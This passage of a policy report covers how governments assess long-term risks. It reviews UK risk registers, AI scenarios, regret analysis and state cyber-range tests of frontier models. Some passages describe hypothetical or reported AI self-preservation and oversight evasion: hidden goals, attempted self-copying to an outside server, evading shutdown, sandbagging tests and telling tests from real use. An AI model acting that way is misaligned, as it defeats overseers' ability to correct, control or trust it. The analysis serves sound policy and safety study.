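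These cases are too few to show whether technology assessment offices predict long-term effects better than other experts. Like other conditional forecasts, their reports are difficult to score, and OTA seldom put numbers on its judgements. Carter's "so remote" could have meant one chance in 20 or one in 10,000, a difference that would matter to a legislator deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on the research.

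## Can national risk registers capture long-term technology risks?

Technology assessment offices study one subject at a time, so their reports do little to help a minister decide whether to worry more about a new weapon or a flood. A risk register, a government's ranked list of threats scored by likelihood and impact, is meant to allow such comparisons. Britain has published its National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public version of a classified document now called the National Security Risk Assessment. The newest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It contains 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

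### How a risk gets onto the list

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal guide to the 2019 assessment, which explains how officials admitted new risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes how they score them. Together, the two documents give these steps:

1. A department proposes a risk and sets out its reasons, with sources.
2. A cross-government committee discusses the proposal. It considers whether the risk would have consequences that no other entry covers, and whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences.
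3. The department that owns the risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" with the help of experts.
4. The owner estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period. The period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, because those threats change quickly, and five years for everything else.
5. The owner scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services. Officials combine these into one impact score.
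6. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the scores, and officials plot the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst plausible version of a risk, after officials discard highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, it is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Using the same standard for every risk stops one department from describing a mild version of its risk while another describes a disaster. But the variations officials discard are the tail risks, which can account for most of the expected harm.

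The likelihood score also runs from 1 to 5. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, and scores 2 to 5 start at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability.

In 2019, a non-malicious risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included. (The guide also prints this as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low.) The 1 in 100,000 threshold is low. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the threshold.

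Another of the 2019 rules is a bigger obstacle for new technologies. It allowed officials to leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it, place it "under review" and look at it again later. The forecasters' figure is a judgement about something that has never happened, so an official could reasonably decide that it did not count as evidence. The rule keeps guesswork off the list, but as a result the risks governments understand least may get no score.

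### What a short window hides

In a hypothetical example, two risks each start with a 0.1% chance of happening per year. Risk A's yearly chance stays constant, while Risk B's doubles every five years, as might happen with a technology that keeps getting cheaper and more powerful.

chance of at least one event = 1 − (the yearly chances of no event, multiplied together)

| Period | Risk A | Risk B |
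|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 30 years | 3% | 27% |

Risks A and B look identical over either of the periods British officials use, but over 30 years B is about nine times as likely as A.

Officials could update the register by reassessing both risks every year. They would see B rise, but its five-year chance would not pass 5% until about year 18. That might be early enough if the safeguard took a year to put in place, but if it took 15 years, it would not be ready until year 33. The right assessment period therefore depends on how long the government needs to prepare. A fixed period of two or five years suits stockpiles and emergency plans better than research programmes or treaties.

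There is also a good reason to use short periods, since forecasts tend to get less accurate further into the future. The 27% depends entirely on B continuing to double for 30 years, and a real department could rarely be sure of that. But reporting only the five-year figure can also imply an assumption about the later years, because a busy minister may read their omission as a sign that nothing will change.

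Until 2019, Britain had two risk assessments, one covering domestic emergencies over five years and the other covering wider national security risks over 20. Officials then merged them into one that covered only two years. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Rees, an astronomer who writes about existential risk, said that two years was not enough when threats such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks might be growing every year. He said the government needed to plan "maybe 20 years ahead".

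### A pandemic at the top of the list

A longer period would not have solved every problem. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's list of civil emergencies from 2005 until the eve of the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials told Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance in any year and could kill 750,000 people. They based the 3% on the three pandemics of the 20th century. Even so, the government was badly prepared for a pandemic.

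The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found that officials had planned for the wrong range of diseases. They used one scenario for pandemic flu and another for any other new infectious disease.

| Assessment | Deaths in a flu pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

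Covid-19 was a new disease that spread on the scale of pandemic flu, so it fitted neither scenario. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a parliamentary committee on risk planning, told the House of Lords (2023) that about 211,000 people had died. He also recalled a senior official's assurance that other governments saw the British assessment as a "gold standard".

The health department based its second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which never became a pandemic. Its expert advisers thought a similar outbreak was likely, but said that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. This caveat had little effect on planning. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessment, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Her point about resources is fair, but SARS and MERS, another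 coronavirus disease, had already shown that such viruses could jump to people and kill them. The Inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable and called its absence from the assessments "a fundamental error".

The Inquiry found four other major flaws:

- Officials planned to cope with mass illness and death from flu, and gave too little thought to preventing the disease from spreading.
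- They treated emergencies one at a time. No one had fully assessed the risks of a lockdown, which partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.
- They paid too little attention to long-term weaknesses, such as poor health and poverty, that would make a pandemic worse.
- They did not connect the assessment to what the country could actually do, such as testing people and tracing their contacts.

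Some of this was well known inside government. Sir Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but less consistently to prevent them. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

Governments could easily repeat the mistake with scenarios when they assess AI. A department with good evidence about cyberattacks might choose an AI-assisted cyberattack to represent all serious AI risks. It might then prepare well for that attack but do nothing about a model that its developer could not control, because the scenario was good enough to make officials feel they had covered the subject.

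### What the reviewers wanted and what changed

Two reviews had made similar criticisms in 2021. One, the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, found the system deficient and too inflexible, and criticised risk assessment as centralised and opaque, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The committee wanted the government to spend less effort on forecasting separate risks and more on general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's summary, *Preparing for extreme risks*. In the later debate, a committee member said the system was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks.

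The other review was the first external review of the method itself. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out its lessons. The Academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk and studying how risks connect. It also thought officials should rank risks mainly by their impact and how well prepared the country is, because likelihood often cannot be estimated with confidence.

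The Inquiry agreed, and for AI this is mostly good advice, since a department could start work on a grave risk without first agreeing on how likely it is. But likelihood still needs some weight, because otherwise the worst disaster anyone could imagine would top every list.

The government said it accepted many of the Lords committee's recommendations. The 2022 assessment included broader pandemic scenarios and considered non-malicious risks over five years instead of two. Since January 2025, officials have reassessed risks more regularly instead of waiting for a new edition, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The 2026 register includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", with a likelihood of 5% to 25% and the highest impact score.

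The 2022 assessment left out "chronic" risks, the government's term for continuous problems that wear down the economy, national security or people's way of life. An "acute" risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response. The 2020 register had included some chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The government did not give chronic risks a full assessment of their own until July 2025.

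### Where AI appears

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks, including AI. It draws on published evidence, workshops about possible futures and a map of how the risks affect one another. It gives no probabilities because its editors thought these less useful for problems that are always present and affect whole systems.

The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI and covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, help with designing biological weapons, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. It does not discuss loss of control over AI systems. A separate entry on large technology companies is unusually direct about structural power. It suggests that a few dominant firms could threaten to relocate unless governments gave them low taxes and lighter regulation.

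The 2026 register also treats AI as a chronic risk, so AI appears on the grid only through other entries. For example, the guide warns that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen the emergencies they are responsible for. This is a sensible way to deal with AI-assisted crime, but it is less useful for harm that AI might cause without criminal involvement.

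In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. In a written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not answer directly but pointed to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and to the technology department's separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government has therefore not ignored the risk, but an entry in one department's register does not put AI next to pandemics and power cuts, where ministers could compare them.

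The division between acute and chronic risks is also a problem for sudden catastrophes that might happen in 15 years. The main register covers acute events that could happen within two to five years, and the chronic list is mainly for slow, continuous damage, so these catastrophes fit neither very well. Loss of control or a climate tipping point could be one. When a member of Parliament asked about tipping points, Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied that the register focuses on acute risks and that officials consider how longer-term trends might change them.

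### The American alternative

The United States has tried assessing risks over a longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess threats, including those from emerging technologies, that could seriously set back civilisation or cause human extinction. The law calls for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. An assessor who followed it would have seen the difference between risks A and B.

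RAND published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the two agencies in 2024. The assessment covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. RAND expected the overall risk to rise over the coming decade. It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and gave no numerical probability for an AI catastrophe.

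| | UK National Risk Register, 2026 | UK *Chronic Risks Analysis*, 2025 | RAND assessment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead? | Two or five years | No fixed period | Mainly the coming decade; the law asked for 30 years |
| How does AI appear? | As an influence on other risks | As one of 26 risks | As one of six threats |
| Probability for AI? | No | No | No |

RAND's caution about AI was reasonable, because Congress could demand a 30-year estimate but not supply the evidence for one. Without a figure, though, a reader can't tell whether AI deserves more money than asteroids, for which astronomers can at least estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. A wide range, with the reasons for each end, would have been more useful to a budget official.

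### Owners and plans

The best argument for a register is that it makes specific departments responsible for spotting risks. Each risk on the British register has a lead department, which must identify serious risks in its field and make sure that plans exist, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The department must also defend its risk scores to a panel of experts with an independent chair.

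Regular scoring can lead officials to revise their assessments. In 2026 they raised the impact rating for a water supply failure to the highest level, after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. The government has also held its largest national pandemic exercise. Because many emergencies have similar consequences, a plan for one can help with another. For example, a working backup generator helps a hospital during a power cut, whether the cause is a storm or an AI-assisted attack.

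A risk's owner may still have no plan for it. From 2008 to 2019, the national assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for this plan, or one for any similar disease, but never received either. It received only interim plans from public health agencies and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Asking to see the plan at any time in those 11 years could have revealed the problem.

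Generators and stockpiles would also do little against a permanent loss of control over AI, which a government would have to prevent. The technology department would need a prevention plan to get the main benefit of its AI risk register, and someone outside the department would need to check that the plan exists.

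## How do scenarios help when probabilities are unknown?

A risk register needs a likelihood score for each entry, and nobody has a reliable score for the most serious AI risks. Scenarios let officials plan without one. A scenario is a coherent description of one plausible future. Officials ask how a policy would work in that future, then ask the same about a very different one.

Britain's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and an updated set in June 2026. Both describe the world in 2030.

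### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The 2023 team combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, a method for working out which combinations of several uncertain factors make sense. It went through these steps:

1. The team chose five uncertainties that mattered a great deal: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries treat one another.
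2. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, combinations.
3. It compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that did not fit together, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.
5. The team wrote a full story for each.

If the team decided that weak AI could not occur alongside very heavy use, eight of the 32 combinations would disappear, because the other three uncertainties could still turn out in eight ways. Rejecting pairs this way saves a lot of work, but one wrong judgement could remove a quarter of the possible futures.

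Because the experts voted for variety, the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) were not necessarily the most likely. They were also all fairly bleak. The report explains that the team left out new British policies so that departments could test their own, and that most experts thought a good outcome would need such policies. The team worked quickly to be ready for an international AI safety summit in November 2023, and warned that it might have missed some evidence.

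### The 2026 scenarios

For the update, the Government Office for Science kept the method and rewrote the evidence. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, because a company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. The five scenarios are:

- Slow Burn: progress slows after 2028, a fall in the market hurts AI investors, and AI adds little to economic growth.
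- Open Frontier: progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Many countries and companies benefit, and so do criminals.
- Augmented Growth: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still direct and check it. Earlier accidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards.
- Transformation Economy: AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth, but companies use it to replace staff. Two American companies dominate, and much of the profit leaves Britain.
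- Take-Off: AI speeds up its own development and outperforms experts at almost every mental task. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and controls critical systems, while the United States and China race each other.

The table shows the scores in the scenario narratives, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
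|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores are rough. An annex to the same report gives Slow Burn 2 for access instead of 3.

Slower AI progress does not guarantee safety in these scenarios. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. A minister who expects slower progress therefore still has reason to prepare for loss of control.

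Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios will leave out most of them. The Office says that legal or cultural barriers, for example, could keep adoption low even if AI is very capable. None of the five scenarios describes that future, because the three that score 3 or more for capability all score at least 4 for adoption.

### The 2023 scenarios against events

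Nobody can give a final verdict on scenarios for 2030 yet, but three years of events allow a rough comparison.

| 2023 scenario | Future it describes | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents | Open-weight models have improved quickly, with China in the lead |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs with capable but narrow systems, and the public objects | Employment of young US workers in exposed jobs has fallen relative to others, but the leading systems are general |
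| AI "Wild West" | Many groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use spread | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems spread fast, and one may be impossible to evaluate fully | Models have become better at telling tests from real use |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere | Capability and investment have grown rapidly |

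The AI Disappoints scenario has matched events least closely. In March 2024, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes roughly half the time. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, or 180 times as long. The largest technology companies also more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

The Government Office for Science replaced this scenario with Slow Burn, and even the lowest capability score now represents AI substantially better than AI in 2026. An assumption that seemed cautious in 2023 was out of date within three years. Departments that keep using an old set of scenarios may therefore test their plans against a future that has become very unlikely.

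Events have matched parts of the other four scenarios, but this is weak evidence of foresight, because almost anything that happens will resemble one of a set this broad and varied. A better test is whether the set missed something important. The Office concluded that its original uncertainties still covered the main issues, though it was judging its own work. Two of the biggest surprises were the American government's turn from safety towards growth and the cheaply trained model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Both fall under the 2023 headings, but an official could not have predicted either from those headings.

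### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The Office had good reasons not to give the 2026 scenarios probabilities. It expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another. The scenarios' probabilities would therefore not have to add up to 100%, and in 2030 nobody could say for certain which scenario had come true.

A detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written. If it makes six independent claims and each has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 12%. A minister who saw "12%" might dismiss the scenario, even though most of its claims would probably come true.

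These reasons apply to the full stories but not to the three trajectories behind them. By 2030 AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off, and experts could give a rough probability range for each. The Office already makes some judgements about likelihood. It expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI, which suggests it considers at least that part of Open Frontier unlikely. A range for each trajectory would have made such judgements easier to challenge.

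### Robust decision making and regret

Scenarios can reveal where a policy might fail, but a minister still has to choose a policy. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at RAND, proposed a method for choosing, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts look for a policy that does tolerably well in many futures instead of the one that does best on average. They use a computer to test each policy under a very large number of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again.

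One way to compare policies is by regret, which measures how much worse a choice turned out than the best available one:

regret = cost of the chosen policy − cost of the best policy in that future

The example below compares three policies across three futures. Conditional rules start fairly light and tighten if AI becomes more dangerous. The costs are invented, and include the burden of the rules and any harm they fail to prevent. Regrets are in brackets.

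| Policy | AI progress slows | AI progress continues | AI progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 5 (0) | 40 (15) | 100 (65) | 65 |
| Conditional rules | 15 (10) | 25 (0) | 50 (15) | 15 |
| Strict rules | 40 (35) | 30 (5) | 35 (0) | 35 |

The largest regret is smallest for conditional rules. They are the best choice in only one of the three futures, but they come close to the best in the other two.

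A minister who is willing to use probabilities can work out the average cost instead.

| Chance that progress slows, continues or takes off | Light rules | Conditional rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 15 | 18.25 | 38.25 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 34.5 | 25 | 36 |

Light rules cost least under the first set of odds, and conditional rules cost least under the second. If the chance of continued progress stays at 15%, conditional rules become cheaper than light ones once the chance of take-off passes about 10%. Two advisers who put the chance of take-off at 15% and 40% can therefore agree to reject light rules without settling their dispute. Arguing about whether the chance is above or below 10% is also easier than arguing about its exact value.

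### The judgements that remain

Scenario analysis without probabilities still relies on judgement, because somebody chooses the futures and their costs. When officials compare only the largest regrets, a future with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one that is almost certain, so the choice to include a future is also a choice to give it weight.

Leaving out a scenario can matter just as much. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed AI would be advanced, so it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two in which progress slows. That was reasonable for a department that wanted to test its plans under pressure and was not choosing between these three kinds of rules. But if officials choosing between them deleted the first column in the same way, strict rules would come out best, with a largest regret of 5, compared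 with 15 for conditional rules.

The costs need just as much scrutiny. A cost of 5 for light rules fits Slow Burn, where security measures contain most harm, but looks much too low for Open Frontier. If the true cost in Open Frontier were 30, conditional rules would have a lower cost than light rules in all three futures, and no set of probabilities could justify light rules.

The figures for conditional rules assume that officials would notice the danger and tighten the rules in time. If they acted too late and the cost of conditional rules in a take-off rose above 70, strict rules would have the lowest maximum regret.

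Adding a new option can also change how the existing policies rank, even if the new option does not come first. Suppose a minister adds a temporary ban on new frontier models, which would cost 60 if progress would otherwise slow or continue, and 5 if it would otherwise take off. The ban's largest regret is 55, so it does not win, but it raises every other policy's regret in a take-off. The largest regret for conditional rules rises to 45, while for strict rules it stays at 35, so strict rules now come first even though neither policy has changed. This is a good reason to use a regret table to find a policy's weak points rather than to choose between policies.

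### The danger of a good story

Some critics think scenarios can distort policy even when officials choose them carefully. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warns that vivid detail makes a future seem more likely. But each added event should make the whole story less likely, because more things have to happen for it to come true. In the Take-Off scenario, for example, a leaked memo suggests that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The memo helps readers picture the danger, but the scenario would be more probable without it.

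Even without probabilities, readers may still fix on one scenario and treat it as the forecast, especially if it frightens them. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), a Canadian government report, presents "visual artifacts" with four scenarios and tells readers that they are not predictions. If Montgomery and Nelson are right, the pictures may influence readers more than the disclaimer does.

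A popular scenario can also create new dangers. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. Fiction can also influence policy. President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot.

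The critics still think governments should use scenarios. People already have stories about the future, and Montgomery and Nelson think it is better to examine them openly than to let them shape policy unnoticed. Relying on probabilities also has dangers. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Earlier that year, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack and exposed real weaknesses, including a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities.

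Another defence of scenarios is about timing. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* argues that foresight helps governments see where and when to intervene before a trend becomes hard to reverse. Given Collingridge's dilemma, this is a good reason to look ahead, but it does not answer the complaint that a vivid story can mislead.

Montgomery and Nelson sensibly recommend using several scenarios, including ordinary ones, and getting experts to write them. The British sets largely do this. Their advice to avoid "heroic assumptions" about technology is riskier. One example they gave in 2020 was assuming machine learning methods that did not yet exist. A writer who followed that rule strictly might have ruled out much of what AI could do by 2026. Officials should be suspicious of scenarios that need many unlikely steps, but a single surprising advance is not enough reason to reject a scenario.

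### Have scenarios changed any decisions?

A vivid scenario can mislead a president, but its vividness may also be what gets the president's attention. Montgomery and Nelson, who are among the critics, cite Ronald Reagan as a case of fiction shaping official judgement. They say that a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans and the television film *The Day After* both strengthened his determination to reduce nuclear dangers, which was hardly a mistake. His religious beliefs also played a part, so it is hard to say how much the briefing or the film mattered alone.

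There is better evidence that departments use the British AI scenarios than that the scenarios have influenced policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government regularly ask for the scenarios and have used them to test policies. Its most detailed example is a health department project in which staff interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to refine the scenarios and explore risks to the health service. The Office describes how staff did this work but does not name a policy that the department changed as a result.

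The government's later choices suggest that the scenarios had limited influence. In its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science identified three "low regret" areas for action: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills, and strengthening international collaboration. In February 2025, however, the government removed bias from the focus of its AI testing institute and joined the United States in declining to sign the joint declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Neither decision proves that ministers ignored the scenarios, since a different party had come to power, other bodies could still work on bias, and Britain continued to cooperate with other countries on AI safety.

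Canada offers a more direct test. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. That gave 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

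- AI hardly improves after the mid-2020s, but its use spreads widely.
- AI outperforms people at many tasks but stops short of matching them at everything.
- Two or more companies or countries control superintelligent AI, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability.
- One company or country controls the only superintelligent AI.
- Nobody can control a superintelligent AI.

Three of the workshop's five scenarios involve superintelligence, while only one of the five British scenarios comes close to it. The organisers favoured extreme futures because they thought governments had neglected them. They considered it very unlikely that people could control superintelligent AI, but included two scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Favouring extreme futures was a legitimate way to find gaps in a plan. But an official who left the workshop more worried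 about superintelligence may have been responding partly to the organisers' choice of scenarios.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue from probability, saying that even a 5% chance of human-level or superintelligent AI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare. They want governments to start soon on both "no regrets" actions, such as stronger cyber defences and protection for whistleblowers, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one future.

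They call the cost of acting "relatively modest" compared with the stakes, but give no estimate. Some of the bets also conflict. One would remove regulatory obstacles to speed up the use of AI, in case progress stalls. Another would set international limits on its use if machines began to displace people from too many decisions. A government can prepare for both, but it eventually has to choose between encouraging wider use and restraining it. A regret table could help with that choice.

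Canada published a national AI strategy in June 2026, 15 months after the workshop. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a collection of expert opinions, says the strategy does not address security and military considerations. One contributor, Balkan Devlen, cites the workshop and argues that the strategy should have named loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse as Canadian security interests, with a budget and someone responsible for them. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom*, finds that the strategy often mentions trust, sovereignty and protection, but considers it industrial policy in substance.

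This suggests that the workshop had little effect on the strategy, even though a department at the centre of government had helped run it. The workshop may still have influenced decisions that are not public, since many attendees worked in security and intelligence. Devlen also hoped that a separate national security strategy, which Canada had yet to publish, would deal with these risks. Governments could make the effect of such exercises easier to see by asking officials to write down their preferred policy before and after, with reasons for any change.

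## What do state testing institutes and international scientific panels add?

It takes a test, rather than a scenario, to establish whether any AI system can break into a company's network without human help. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and other countries have set up institutes to run such tests. International scientific panels instead review existing evidence, as the IPCC has done for climate change since 1988.

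### From a test result to advice

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside government with more than 100 technical specialists. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that it exists to study what the most advanced models can do, help developers make them safer before release, and give ministers independent evidence.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the dates for one recent case, which shows how a result becomes advice:

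1. OpenAI gave the institute a version of its GPT-6.2 Astra model before release, with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.
2. From 10 to 13 November the institute tested it on a simulated company network. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, had reviewed the network's design.
3. OpenAI launched the model later that month and rated its cyber ability "Critical" on the company's own scale.
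4. On 1 December the institute published its results, which supported that rating.
5. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

This advice was for organisations that might be attacked. The public results came out about two weeks after the launch, too late for outsiders to use them to argue for a delay, though ministers may have known the results sooner.

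Test results also reach Parliament. In May the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan quoted this finding in September, in a statement that also covered £115 million for two new programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents. It is hard to say how much the finding contributed to the spending, because several incidents over the summer had also alarmed ministers.

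### Simulated break-ins, April to December

The AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table combines Constantin's figures for the hardest network with figures for the earlier ones from the news site Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

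| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
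| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models on the small network. If the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, the later one would still come out at least three successes ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably higher than that.

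Models from more than one company have improved. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulations, after Anthropic's. Attacks have also become cheaper. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor.

The series is good evidence that cyber ability rose quickly, but it cannot give an exact rate, because the institute changed the networks as well as the models. Zero Energy is also of little use for measuring further gains in success rate, since no model can do better than 12 out of 12. It took five months to build, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to stay useful for much longer. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every five months, it doubled while the network was being built,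 so testers also have trouble keeping pace with the technology.

### What a test can establish about later risk

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have it. The testers may have allowed too little time or supplied the wrong tools, or the model may have done worse on purpose. A success does prove that the ability exists, so officials should give more weight to a dangerous result than to a reassuring one.

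GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 do not mean that a member of the public could use it to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

OpenAI can keep the safeguards on because it controls access to the model. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model once they download it, so a test without safeguards is a reasonable preview of what people might do if an open-weight model reached the same level. The warning time depends on how far open-weight models are behind the leading ones.

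A cyber range gives much less evidence about loss of control. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people want), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Testers on a cyber range tell the model to attack, so they learn how capable it is but not whether it would attack without being told to.

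Officials can also extend the trend. If the length of cyber tasks kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years. This would be a forecast of ability rather than damage, because defenders can use the same models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reported that two British pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend partly on things cyber ranges don't measure, such as how quickly a hospital repairs its systems.

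Testing can itself be dangerous. In one of the summer's incidents, an AI agent with internet access at the institute did things its testers had not intended. The institute stopped the work, published an investigation and began to tighten its limits on internet access. Its openness is reassuring, but an organisation that tests dangerous models needs outsiders to check its own safety.

### Access by invitation

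The institute was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI let it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called the institute's work "invaluable" but stressed that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily. Nothing guarantees that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about a model's safety.
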